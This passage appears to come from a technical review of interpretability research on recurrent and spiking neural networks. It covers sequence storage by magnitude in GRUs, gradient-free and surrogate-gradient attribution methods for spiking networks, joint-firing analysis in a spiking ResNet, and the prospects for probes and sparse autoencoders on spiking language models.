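The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The 2025 study describes a search that works from both ends. These findings are compatible because, in the 2025 account, conflicting pieces of path suppress each other and the strongest one prevails, without any comparison of values.

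The explanation is still incomplete, since 21 of the channels have no label. Interpretation is also easier in Sokoban than it would be in language, because each number in the state corresponds to a square on the board, which isn't true of an LSTM that reads text.

### Storing a sequence by magnitude

Linear probes worked well on the Sokoban network. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found networks where such probes fail almost completely, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. The team trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. Networks of every size repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, so the state at the end of the input must contain the whole sequence.

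Csordás and colleagues expected each position in the sequence to have its own directions in the state. To find them, they trained a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then replaced one position's dimensions with those from a run on a different sequence. If they were right, only the output token at that position should change. They also ran the same test with directions for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

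Neither version worked in the smallest networks, so they looked at the gates. In the 1,024-unit network, different gates closed abruptly at different positions, freezing a different part of the state for each token. In the 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new token entered the state at a smaller scale than the last. This suggested that the network encodes a token's position by the scale of that token in the state.

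A state with a single number can show how this could work. Let token A be +1 and token B be −1. Multiply the first token by 1, the second by 0.4, the third by 0.4² = 0.16 and so on, then add the results. The sequence A B B is stored as 1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44. This is positive, so the first token must be A, because the later tokens together are too small to change the sign. The network outputs A, receives it back as its next input and subtracts 1. This leaves −0.56, so the next token is B. Subtracting −0.4 leaves −0.16, so the last token is also B. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion representation", because the network has to peel off the outer layer to reach the next one.

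To test this in the real networks, they learned a vector $E$ for each token and a set of scales $s_j$ for each position $j$, then replaced one token with another by

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}) .$$

The table shows how often each kind of edit produced the intended sequence:

| Units in the network | Directions for each position | Directions for each pair | Scale for each position |
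|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The edit by scale also works in the large networks, which have separate directions for each position. Its success therefore doesn't prove that a network stores position by magnitude, and the case that the small networks do so depends on the failure of the other two edits. The edit scales each number in the state separately, so it can partly imitate gates that close at different times.

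The small networks are probably also messier than the one-number example. With a factor of 0.4, the ninth token would be stored at less than a thousandth the size of the first. 16-bit numbers are too imprecise for a difference that small, yet the networks still worked with them. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the networks store the sequence redundantly in several parts of the state.

### What probes and sparse autoencoders would miss

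In the one-number example, the state determines all three tokens, but a linear probe is a single cut-off and can reliably identify only the first, which is given by the state's sign. For the second token, the states in increasing order go B, B, A, A, B, B, A, A, so the best cut-off is right for six of the eight sequences. For the third token, the best cut-off is right for five, where guessing would get four.

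The real networks gave a similar result. On the 64-unit GRUs, a linear probe recovered 1% of whole sequences and a small nonlinear network recovered 4%. A probe that repeatedly reads the largest token and subtracts it recovered 97%. So a probe's failure, even a nonlinear probe's, doesn't show that the information is absent.

The networks stored the sequence in this way only if they received their own outputs as inputs, which lets them remove each token from the stored sequence. When Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit GRUs without this feedback, a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences.

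The memory is a sum of scaled token vectors, so adding the right vector changes one token and leaves the others alone. A researcher could therefore steer the second token, even though a linear probe couldn't read it as it would an ordinary linear feature.

Csordás and colleagues did not train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it would probably learn one atom per token, because a token has roughly the same direction at every position. For the sequence A C C, the atom for C would have a coefficient of 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56. Someone who labelled this atom from examples would write "the sequence contains C" and miss the order. The SAE might also drop the last tokens, because their contributions are so small that leaving them out hardly affects the reconstruction error.

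A later result is compatible with these findings. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained ten GRUs to reverse lists of up to six letters and replaced the part that reads the list with a formula, $W\big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\big) + b$. Here $f_i$ is a vector for a letter, $r_i$ is a vector for its position and $\otimes$ is the outer product. The rest of the network still gave the right answer for at least 99.98% of lists. Storage by magnitude also fits this formula if the position vectors are just the numbers 1, 0.4 and 0.16, so the formula's success doesn't show whether each position has its own direction.

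### Whether large models do the same

No one seems to have found storage by magnitude in a large model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists it only for the GRUs studied by Csordás and colleagues. Most of the exceptions to the hypothesis that it lists for large language models involve other shapes, such as circles for the days of the week and spirals for numbers. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that a vector's length and direction have partly different functions in transformers, but this differs from storing several items at different scales.

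This kind of nonlinear memory is probably rare. It suits recall in a fixed order, while a language model often has to retrieve one item from the middle of a text. It also appeared only in small networks with 48 or 64 dimensions, too few to give each of 30 tokens a separate direction in each of about ten positions, which would take 300. Even a shortage of dimensions doesn't always lead to it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes recurrent networks with only two numbers in their state that had to report features after a delay. These networks tended to drop features instead, keeping five with no delay, three with a delay of one step and only one with a delay of three or more.

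However, Csordás and colleagues point out that large language models also fit a huge number of features into a comparatively small residual stream, which could create the same pressure. They suspect that state-space models could also store sequences this way, but they did not test this.

State-space models already have part of the mechanism, because their gates shrink older writes. The sizes of the writes can therefore encode the order of the tokens, with the newest the largest. Whether a trained model uses these sizes to keep track of order is an open question. A researcher could start by giving Mamba short lists of words and checking whether a probe that decodes and removes one word at a time recovers more of the list from the recurrent state than a linear probe does.

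## Explaining a spiking network's decisions from its spikes

In a spiking network, the voltage that serves as memory stays inside each unit, and other units receive only its spikes. Much of the work on explaining these networks concerns *attribution*, or scoring each part of the input by how much it contributed to one decision. Many attribution methods rely on gradients, but all-or-nothing spikes don't have useful gradients.

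### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The usual model of a spiking unit is the *leaky integrate-and-fire neuron*. At every step it keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of its voltage $u$, adds its weighted input, and fires if the voltage is above a threshold $\theta$. Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals*, write this as

$$u_t = \lambda u_{t-1} + \sum_j w_j\, o_{j,t} - \theta\, o_{t-1},$$

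where $o$ is 1 for a spike and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight on the input from neuron $j$. The last term lowers the voltage after a spike. Other versions reset it to zero.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, $\theta = 1$ and the total input is 0.6 at every step. The voltage goes 0.6, 0.9, 1.05, so the neuron fires at step 3. The voltage then drops to 0.125, and the next spike comes at step 7. Here is what happens with other inputs:

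| Input at every step | Voltage | First spike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.49, 0.735, 0.858, … (never above 0.98) | Never |
| 0.6 | 0.6, 0.9, 1.05 | Step 3 |
| 0.61 | 0.61, 0.915, 1.068 | Step 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.7, 1.05 | Step 2 |

For any input between about 0.572 and 0.666, the first spike comes at step 3, so the gradient of the spike time is zero in this range. Just above 0.666, the spike jumps to step 2, and the gradient is undefined at the jump. An attribution method that multiplies the input by this gradient would give the input of 0.6 a score of zero, although the neuron would never fire without it.

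The flat stretches come partly from dividing time into steps. *Causal pieces* (2025) works with neurons in continuous time, whose exact spike times can be calculated from the input spikes that came before. A slightly stronger input makes the spike slightly earlier, so the spike time has an ordinary gradient. But there is still no gradient for the change between firing and not firing.

### What a surrogate gradient measures

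Training gets around the zero gradients by computing them from a smooth stand-in for the threshold. The stand-in's slope is called a *surrogate gradient*. Kim and Panda use a triangle,

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial u} \approx 0.3\, \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \left|\frac{u - \theta}{\theta}\right|\right).$$

With a threshold of 1, the surrogate's slope is 0.18 at a voltage of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.9, 0.285 at 1.05, and zero at 2 or more. *Unveiling the Spatial-temporal Effective Receptive Fields of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes the surrogate as intended to give a gradient only to neurons near the threshold. This makes sense for training, because a small change to the weights can affect only those neurons' firing, but it is less suitable for attribution. A neuron with a voltage of 2.5 fires because of its input, but the surrogate gives that input no credit.

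The problem is easy to measure with *integrated gradients*, an attribution method that moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. In an ordinary network, the scores add up to the change in the output. For a single spiking neuron whose voltage rises from 0 to 2, the output changes by 1, but the scores add up to only 0.3, the area under the triangle. In *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems*, Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot (2026) found that the scores missed the change in the output by a median of 24% in a small spiking transformer that classifies images.

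Scores that don't add up can still rank the inputs usefully. In *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks*, Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch (2023) computed surrogate gradients of the winning output neuron's spike count. They also adapted integrated gradients to recordings from an event camera, which sends a spike only where something moves. Because a spike can't be partly present, they gradually added the recording's time steps instead of dimming the input. On a dataset of hand gestures, deleting the highest-scoring 5% of possible spike positions eliminated the network's original prediction.

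Gradients did less well on small photographs. When Bitar and colleagues deleted pixels instead of spikes, two black-box methods, LIME and RISE, did better. These methods change parts of the image and measure how the output changes, so they work on any network, but they are slow. LIME took about 50 seconds per map, compared with 1.5 seconds for integrated gradients and 0.03 seconds for a plain gradient. Speed may be one reason to use gradients in practice. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), for example, uses them to explain a spiking model that detects financial fraud.

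### Scoring neurons by the gaps between their spikes

Kim and Panda also tried surrogate gradients in a version of Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap by weighting each channel of a convolutional layer by its gradient. The heatmaps for early layers were blurry, which Kim and Panda attribute to errors that build up as the approximate gradient passes back through the layers.

Their alternative, Spike Activation Map (SAM), needs no gradient and no class label. It builds on an observation from neuroscience that spikes in quick succession carry more information, because they are more likely to make the next neuron fire. If a neuron fires at step $t$, its score is

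$$N_t = \sum_{t'} e^{-\gamma (t - t')},$$

where the sum runs over its earlier spikes and $\gamma$ sets how fast old spikes stop counting. A neuron that is silent at step $t$ scores zero. Take $\gamma = 0.5$ and a neuron that fires at step 10. If it also fired at steps 8 and 9, its score is 0.97. If it fired at steps 2 and 4 instead, the score is 0.07. Adding the scores over all channels at each location gives one heatmap per layer and time step.

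Kim and Panda tested SAM on an 11-layer convolutional network and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. They compared SAM's maps with Grad-CAM maps from a non-spiking network, and for each image counted only the time step where the two agreed best. The test therefore measures how closely SAM's maps resemble a different method's explanation of a different network, but not whether the marked regions affected the spiking network's decision.

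Kim and Panda also ran SAM on a converted network, which is a spiking network made by copying the weights of an ordinary one. Its maps agreed less well with Grad-CAM than those for a network trained with surrogate gradients, and Kim and Panda concluded that surrogate training makes networks more interpretable. But a converted network approximates the ordinary network it was copied from, so it should rely on much the same parts of the image. The lower agreement could just as well mean that SAM works poorly on converted networks.

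Some more direct evidence supports SAM. When Kim and Panda joined two photographs into one image, the heatmap at first covered both objects and then settled on the one that the network named.

However, SAM's score is a running count of recent spikes, so it measures how active a neuron is and doesn't account for the weights that carry this activity to the output. Bitar and colleagues tested whether activity is a good guide by deleting the input spikes that SAM scored highest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, SAM did worse than deleting spikes at random in all three layers they tried. Reversing SAM's ranking did better than random. On the hand gestures, though, the original ranking beat the reversed one. A user can't tell in advance which result to expect on a new network, so SAM's maps are risky to rely on without a deletion test.

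### Adding weights and missing spikes

Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*, kept SAM's spike score but added the weights and the voltages of the output neurons. Their method, Temporal Spike Attribution, follows every path from an input to an output. For each path it multiplies the spike scores of the neurons along the way by the weights between them, and then by the probability of the class, which comes from the output voltages. Suppose an input with a spike score of 0.9 connects with weight 0.5 to a hidden neuron with a score of 0.8, which connects with weight −0.6 to a class with probability 0.7. The path contributes

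$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times (-0.6) \times 0.7 \approx -0.15,$$

so this input counts as evidence against the class. SAM can't make that distinction.

A second version also counts missing spikes. While a neuron is silent, the next neuron's voltage leaks away, so each silent step subtracts a small amount, $e^{-\gamma(t-t')}/B$, from the silent neuron's score, where $B$ is the number of neurons in the layer.

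Nguyen and colleagues used two tasks. In the artificial task, two sensors switch on and off, and the network identifies which of the four combinations is present. In the other, the network identifies a person's activity from real recordings of sensors in two people's homes, such as one in the bed and one on the toaster. The networks reached 93–98% accuracy on the artificial task but only 50–52% on the real one, where always guessing the most common activity would give 9%.

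To measure faithfulness, they flipped the highest-scoring stretches of the input first, from on to off or the reverse, and tracked accuracy. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better:

| Task and network | SAM | Spikes and weights | With missing spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 1 layer | 0.628 | 0.404 | 0.115 |
| Artificial, 2 layers | 0.762 | 0.809 | 0.426 |
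| Artificial, 3 layers | 0.822 | 0.813 | 0.520 |
| Home sensors, 1 layer | 0.329 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Home sensors, 2 layers | 0.655 | 0.633 | 0.170 |
| Home sensors, 3 layers | 0.377 | 0.505 | 0.154 |

Counting missing spikes helped in every case, while the weights alone made a clear difference only in the one-layer networks. The benefit of counting missing spikes is plausible for sensor data, where the absence of a signal can be informative, for example by indicating that nobody is in the bathroom. On the artificial task, a silent sensor is half of the definition of two classes and the entire definition of a third.

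Nguyen and colleagues' other measures are less informative. One test shuffles every part of the input with a score of exactly zero and checks that the prediction stays the same. The version with missing spikes scored 96–100%, but it gives silent inputs nonzero scores too, so there were probably few inputs to shuffle. They also report that their explanations are far more stable and compact than SAM's. Both measures depend on the size of the scores, and multiplying by several weights below 1 makes their scores tiny, as they point out. Dividing all of SAM's scores by 100 would improve its results in the same way.

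The multiplication causes a more serious problem in deeper networks. The scores for a single sensor tend to alternate between positive and negative over time. When the method includes missing spikes, a silent input followed by a silent hidden neuron gives two negative numbers. Their product is positive, so the path can count as evidence for a class even though no spike passed along it. Nguyen and colleagues do not consider the method mature enough for practical use.

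### Comparing an image with what the network expects

Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues (2024), in *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take a different approach, which depends on how the network learned. In *forward-forward* training, a method that Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, no error signal travels back through the layers. The network sees each training image once with the right label attached and once with a wrong one. Every layer separately adjusts its weights to be active in the first case and quiet in the second. One measure of a layer's activity is

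$$G = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n^2,$$

where $c_n$ is the number of spikes from neuron $n$. Three neurons with 4, 0 and 2 spikes give 6.7, and with 1, 0 and 1 spikes they give 0.7. To classify a new image, the network tries every label and picks the one that produces the most activity. Surrogate gradients are still necessary, but only within a layer.

Networks trained this way tend to produce a separate cluster of activity patterns for each class. Terres-Escudero and colleagues use the distance to these clusters to recognise images unlike any in the training data. Across 20 pairs of simple image datasets, their method averaged an AUROC of 92.3%, compared with 84.4% for an earlier spiking-network method.

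They then use the clusters to explain what is unusual about an image $x$. First they train a decoder $D$, an ordinary non-spiking network, to rebuild images from the first layer's average spiking activity. Then they search for an activity pattern $\ell$ that minimises

$$\lVert D(\ell) - x \rVert_2 + \alpha\, d(\ell, \mathcal{L}_c),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest stored pattern for class $c$. The result decodes to an image that still looks like $x$ but fits the class better. Subtracting it from $x$ gives the map. Positive values mark something that doesn't belong, such as an added square, and negative values mark something missing, such as an erased stripe.

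No one has measured how faithful these maps are. Terres-Escudero and colleagues altered handwritten digits and Japanese characters with squares, stripes and noise, and judged the maps by eye. They selected examples at random, kept the ones that showed the method's abilities most clearly, and tuned $\alpha$ by hand for each. In those examples, the maps highlight the alterations, along with some distortion at the edges of the characters.

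Even a perfect map here might reveal little about the spiking network. The decoder was trained only on normal images, so it may remove an added square regardless of what the network's neurons respond to. Repeating the procedure with an untrained spiking network would be a good control, because a first layer of 1,400 neurons with random weights might preserve enough of a 784-pixel image to give similar maps.

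### Attribution in spiking transformers

The networks in these tests were small, and newer spiking models are larger and built differently. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reports that the best spiking transformers classify more than 85% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Their attention layers use spikes for queries, keys and values, and have no softmax (*Spike-driven Vision-Language-Action Model*, 2026). The attention score between two positions is therefore the number of spikes that the query and key share, times a constant. For example, a query of 1, 0, 1, 1 and a key of 1, 1, 0, 1 share two spikes.

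Sotero and colleagues study a type of spiking network that also applies a threshold to the attention score, so each position either attends to another or doesn't. Their method, *thermal integration*, treats every threshold in the network as if it could be noisy. A unit whose input is $h$ above its threshold fires with probability $\sigma(h/T)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $T$ is a temperature. If $h = 0.5$, the probability is 99% at a temperature of 0.1 and 51% at a temperature of 10. At zero temperature, the unit has an ordinary threshold with no noise.

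The method works on an image cut into 64 patches:

1. Heat all the units that belong to each patch until they fire at random, but at their usual average rate.
2. Cool the patches in stages, one patch at a time in random order.
3. After each change, credit the difference in the class score to the patch that has just cooled.
4. Repeat 16 times and average.

The credits add up exactly to the difference between the fully heated network and the real one. The method doesn't need gradients or a blank image to start from.

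Sotero and colleagues compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10, using small spiking transformers with 64% accuracy. One competitor was Shapley value sampling, which removes patches in random order and averages each patch's effect. A researcher has to decide what a removed patch looks like, and this turns out to matter a lot. The table shows the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability as the most important patches disappear (lower is better):

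| Method | Patches turn black | Patches blur | Patches turn grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal integration | 0.168 | 0.370 | 0.201 |
| Shapley sampling with black patches | 0.121 | 0.390 | 0.228 |
| Shapley sampling with blurred patches | 0.208 | 0.204 | 0.186 |
| Shapley sampling with grey patches | 0.206 | 0.343 | 0.106 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.196 | 0.408 | 0.247 |
| Random scores | 0.404 | 0.568 | 0.426 |

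Each version of Shapley sampling ranks first on the deletion test that removes patches the same way it does. This is a reason for caution about deletion tests in general, including those of Bitar and colleagues, because a method can score well by removing inputs the way the test does. Across six deletion tests, thermal integration never ranked first, but it was always in the top four of ten methods, while every other method ranked sixth or lower at least once.

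The method also takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results. One map takes 13,328 runs of the network, compared with 1,040 for Shapley sampling, and maps from two halves of the same samples had a correlation of only 0.63. Scores that add up exactly can still be poor. A variant that heated only the attention links, to a state where half of them were on, produced scores with an exact sum, but they did no better than random scores. A patch's score also may not reflect that patch alone. After the first attention layer, the units at one patch's position carry information from other patches too, so heating them removes more than that patch's own contribution.

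### Explanations that a solver can prove

Very small networks can be explained without deletion tests. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) trained networks whose weights are all 0 or 1 (in some cases −1, 0 or 1) and whose neurons don't leak. Such a network can be written exactly as a set of logical formulas, with one true-or-false variable for each neuron at each time step. Starting from all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, a logic solver drops one pixel at a time and checks whether the remaining pixels still guarantee the output, whatever values the dropped ones take. If they don't, the solver restores the pixel.

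The final set is enough to determine the network's output at that time step, and every pixel in it is needed. By comparison, 47% of the pixels that SHAP, a popular black-box method, marked as relevant had no connection to the hidden layer. That figure fell from 57% to 37% as Kar and colleagues increased the number of samples SHAP used from 10,000 to a million.

Explanations with this guarantee are large and slow to compute. For networks with 8 to 32 hidden neurons that tell three digits apart, the explanations contained 98 to 214 pixels on average and took the faster of two solvers three to eight minutes. For all ten digits, they contained up to 437 pixels, more than half the image, and it is hard for a person to learn anything from an explanation that large. They are so large partly because the guarantee has to cover every possible setting of the other pixels, including settings that produce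 unrecognizable images. The result also depends on the order in which the solver tries the pixels, so another order could give a different, equally valid set.

### Which inputs, but not which computation

All of these methods explain a decision by pointing to parts of the input. In the home-sensor data, Nguyen and colleagues found that the network recognised breakfast from an active toaster sensor and no signal from the bathroom. The network might have a hidden neuron that fires only for this combination, or it might add up two separate pieces of evidence at the output. Both could produce the same attribution map, but only in the first case could a researcher find and edit an internal feature for the combination. Kar and colleagues' formulas include every hidden neuron, but their explanations list only pixels. SAM can produce a map for a hidden layer, but as *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026)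 points out, it scores neurons one at a time and so can't show which groups work together.

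## Looking inside spiking networks

Attribution maps don't show what a spiking network computes between its input and output. To find out, a researcher first has to decide which numbers to treat as the network's activations. In a transformer, the residual stream is the obvious choice. A spiking neuron has both a voltage and a series of spikes, so a feature could depend on the number of spikes, their timing, the voltage, or a group of neurons firing together.

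### Counts, times and voltages

Take a neuron that keeps half of its voltage at each step and fires above a threshold of 1. It receives spikes from one other neuron, through a connection of weight 0.7. The table shows two spike trains it might receive over eight steps:

| Spikes received | Number of spikes | Voltage | Does the neuron fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 2 | 0.7, 1.05 | Yes, at step 2 |
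| 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 2 | 0.7, 0.35, 0.175, 0.088, 0.744, then falling | No |

A probe that uses only spike counts reads 2 in both cases, so it misses a difference that determines whether the next neuron fires. Over eight time steps, a neuron can produce 256 different spike trains but only nine different counts.

The relative timing of spikes in different neurons is even harder for a linear probe to detect. Suppose neurons A and B each fire once, at step 1 or step 2, and the feature is whether they fire together. Even a linear probe that reads every spike at every step can't classify all four combinations correctly, because no weighted sum of the spikes is higher for both matching cases than for both non-matching cases. A single spiking neuron can tell them apart if it receives both inputs with weight 0.6, because its voltage reaches 1.2 when the spikes coincide and at most 0.9 when they don't.

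Researchers can also read the voltage, as *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) does. *Time to Spike?* (2025) describes a network output that averages voltages over time instead of counting spikes. Voltages vary continuously, which suits most existing tools, but they can mislead. If the threshold is 1, a neuron whose voltage peaks at 0.98 sends nothing to other neurons, so a probe could find information there that the rest of the network never receives. The reset can also give nearly identical inputs very different voltages. An input of 0.99 leaves a voltage of 0.99, while an input of 1.01 triggers a spike and leaves 0.01 once the neuron subtracts its threshold. Researchers can correct for this by adding the threshold back whenever the neuron fires.

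### Whether trained networks use timing

In *Beyond Rate Coding*, Yu, Sun and Goodman (2025) tested whether spiking networks learn to use spike timing. They took recordings of spoken digits, converted to spikes, and randomly deleted spikes until each input neuron fired the same number of times in every recording. An ordinary network given only the spike counts then performed at chance (5% accuracy). A spiking network reached 23%, and one that could also learn a delay for each neuron's spikes reached 48%.

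These networks had only timing to learn from, so the result doesn't show that a spiking network would use timing when counts are also informative. Yu and colleagues got better evidence by training spiking networks normally on the original recordings and then playing the test recordings backwards, which changes the order of the spikes but not their number. The networks' accuracy fell below that of the ordinary network that saw only counts, so they must have relied partly on timing.

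Yu and colleagues also moved the input spikes by random amounts, typically about 25 milliseconds. Moving every spike independently left accuracy more than 10% above that of the counts-only network, but moving all of a neuron's spikes by the same amount removed the advantage. They conclude that fine timing between neurons matters more than the intervals between one neuron's spikes. But moving every spike independently also destroys fine timing between neurons, while barely changing the average time of each neuron's spikes, so the networks may depend on roughly when each input neuron is active. If the same is true of hidden neurons, which the study didn't examine, a probe could do well with spike counts from a few broad time windows.

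### Groups of neurons that fire together

*Rare Events, Real Signals*, from June 2026, seems to be the most detailed study so far of a spiking network's internal activity. It examines a spiking version of ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier, using a method that the same group had used on the visual cortex of mice. The network has 11.2 million parameters, receives each image for four time steps, and correctly classifies 72.18% of test images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The researchers recorded 7,500 to 9,000 neurons per layer on all 10,000 test images.

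For each neuron, they looked for neurons in the previous layer that tend to fire at the same time steps. They measured this with the spike time tiling coefficient,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[c(P_A, T_B) + c(P_B, T_A)\big], \qquad c(P, T) = \frac{P - T}{1 - PT},$$

where $P_A$ is the share of neuron A's spikes that coincide with a spike from B, and $T_B$ is the share of time steps at which B fires. If both neurons fire at 10% of steps and 40% of their spikes coincide, the coefficient is 0.31. If only 10% coincide, as chance predicts, it is zero. The researchers repeated the calculation 150 times with the spike trains shifted in time, and counted a pair as connected if its real coefficient was more than four standard deviations above the average. Between 7% and 14% of pairs passed. A neuron's *group* is the set of all neurons in the previous layer that are connected to it in this sense.

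A neuron's probability of firing stays low until enough of its group fires at once, and then rises roughly in a straight line. This resembles the ReLU function of ordinary networks, $\max(0, x)$. On average, the rise begins when about 16% of the group fires together, a level the group exceeds only about 8% of the time. Which members fire makes little difference. Classifiers given every member's spikes predicted the neuron's firing only slightly better than classifiers given only the total.

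The ReLU curve doesn't fit all neurons, though. In one analysis, the researchers left out neurons with a poor fit ($R^2$ of 0.8 or less). This excluded only 11 neurons in the last layer but 5,946 in a middle layer, most of the neurons recorded there.

They also found each neuron's preferred class, the one its firing gives the most information about. In the last layer, when more of a neuron's group fired, the image was more likely to show that neuron's preferred class or a similar one. The researchers conclude that information about the class is concentrated in rare moments of joint firing. But each class makes up only 1% of the test images, so a neuron that detects one class should be active rarely, however the network encodes it. Repeating the analysis with a few common classes would show whether the rarity comes from the network or from the dataset.

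Next, they kept the groups fixed and changed the images. When random noise made up 90% of each image, neurons fired less. Many neurons in a group fired together less often, and when they did, it was mostly on images unrelated to the preferred class. Adversarial images, whose pixels are changed slightly to increase the network's error, reduced accuracy and altered the response curves mainly in the early and middle layers. The neurons with the most information about the class changed least. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect adversarial images from joint firing. It could serve as a safety monitor, but they don't report its accuracy.

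As a control, they shuffled the trained weights within each layer. In the early and middle layers, about as many pairs passed the test for a connection as before, so a significant correlation isn't evidence that the network has learned anything. The ReLU-like curves disappeared, and the deeper layers no longer formed coherent groups. The researchers take this as evidence that learning creates the groups. However, shuffling also silenced much of the network, leaving fewer than 40% of neurons active in the early layers they examined and fewer than 10% in the middle ones. Neurons that hardly fire can't form groups, so a fairer control would adjust the thresholds to restore the original firing rates.

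All of this evidence is correlational, and the researchers leave causal tests to later work. Some of their results are predictable, because each neuron in a convolutional network receives signals from only a small patch of the previous layer, while its group can include neurons outside that patch. In the last pair of layers, neurons with no direct connection to the neuron are about as likely to belong to its group as neurons with one. Silencing the unconnected members could not change the neuron's response. They probably fire with it because they respond to the same images.

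### Spiking language models

The largest spiking models are language models, and many of them reuse parts of non-spiking architectures. *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026) describes SpikeGPT as a spiking model built on RWKV, and notes that SpikeLM and SpikeLLM keep ordinary softmax attention.

Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, converted the transformer Qwen2.5-7B into spiking models with 7 and 76 billion parameters. Their neurons have no leak. Each activation $x$ that enters a weight matrix becomes a whole number of spikes,

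$$s = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{V}\right), \qquad V = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{mean}(|x|),$$

where $V$ is a threshold that adapts to the size of the activations and $k$ controls how many spikes there are. If $V$ is 0.2, an activation of 1.0 becomes 5. The model can then spread this number over time in several ways. In one of them, a spike at step $t$ is worth $2^{t-1}$, so 5 becomes a spike at step 1 and another at step 3.

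In this code, 7 takes three spikes and 8 takes only one, so a probe on the number of spikes would give very inaccurate results. A researcher can instead recover the original activation, with some rounding error, by multiplying the whole number by $V$. On an ordinary graphics processor, the model computes these whole numbers in a single step and doesn't need to produce spikes. For interpretability, it is therefore close to a non-spiking model with rounded activations, and its memory is in its attention and linear-attention layers, not in voltages. The 5-billion-parameter *SpikingBrain2.0* also uses whole-number coding, which reduces performance by only 0.69%. Probes and sparse autoencoders should work on such models about as well as on other hybrids, but no one seems to have tested this.

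Other designs depend more on timing. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (Zhao, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) presents versions of BERT and GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, in which each neuron fires at most once per time window. The spike's timing encodes the value, so a researcher would have to convert spike times into numbers before using a probe. These models do about as well as the originals on language understanding and commonsense reasoning but clearly worse at predicting text.

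Published analyses of the internals of spiking language models seem to consist of visualizations. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) includes heatmaps of how much each layer fires at each time step, and interprets focused firing in the deeper layers as a sign of refined representations. These heatmaps show where the network is active, but not what the activity represents. *SpikeDecoder* (2026) displays the vectors that a small spiking GPT assigns to characters. No published study seems to use probes, sparse autoencoders or patching to find out what a spiking language model represents.

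### Probes on spikes

At least one simple probe result comes from speech recognition. Anon and Emon (2026) trained an encoder that turns sound into spikes for a network that recognises 35 spoken words, described in *Adaptive Speech-to-Spike Encoding for Spiking Neural Networks*. The encoder keeps a running estimate of the loudness in each frequency band. When the true value differs from the estimate by more than one step, the encoder sends a spike and moves the estimate by that step. A second, finer estimate tracks what remains. Training adjusts the two step sizes.

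A classifier trained directly on the learned encoder's spikes recognised 71.63% of words, compared with 63.72% for one trained on spikes from an encoder with a fixed step size. The learned encoder also used fewer spikes, 2,119 per recording instead of 2,982. Its output therefore makes the words easier to separate. The complete network reached 94.97%, but the classifier was trained only on the input to the spiking neurons, so it doesn't show how the hidden layers improve accuracy.

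A researcher could probe the hidden layers using every spike at every step, but the probe might memorise the data. The last layer of the spiking ResNet-18 has 8,192 neurons, so four time steps give 32,768 inputs for 10,000 test images. A linear probe with that many inputs could probably fit random labels, which makes Hewitt and Liang's random-label check essential. To use fewer inputs, the researcher could instead give each neuron a trace that rises by 1 with each spike and decays between spikes. It would be best to train separate probes on counts, traces and voltages, because if only the trace probe works, the information is in the timing.

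### Sparse autoencoders on spikes

No one seems to have published a sparse autoencoder, activation patching or circuit study of a spiking network, so the requirements of these methods have to be inferred from how spiking neurons work.

Raw spikes are a poor target for the squared error that SAEs usually minimise. If a neuron fires at 2% of steps, an SAE that has learned nothing and always predicts no spike has an average error of only 0.02. Squared error also gives too much weight to small timing mistakes. Leaving out a spike adds 1 to the error, while predicting it one step late adds 2, because the missing spike and the extra one both count. If the target is instead a trace of the spikes that keeps 90% of its value at each step, being one step late adds only a fifth as much error as leaving the spike out.

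A better target may be the total weighted input that a neuron receives before its threshold. This input is a real number and a linear function of the incoming spikes, so contributions from different features add up, as an SAE assumes. But it covers only one time step. To find a feature such as "A fires, then B", each dictionary atom would have to cover several steps, which would make the dictionary larger and the atoms harder to label.

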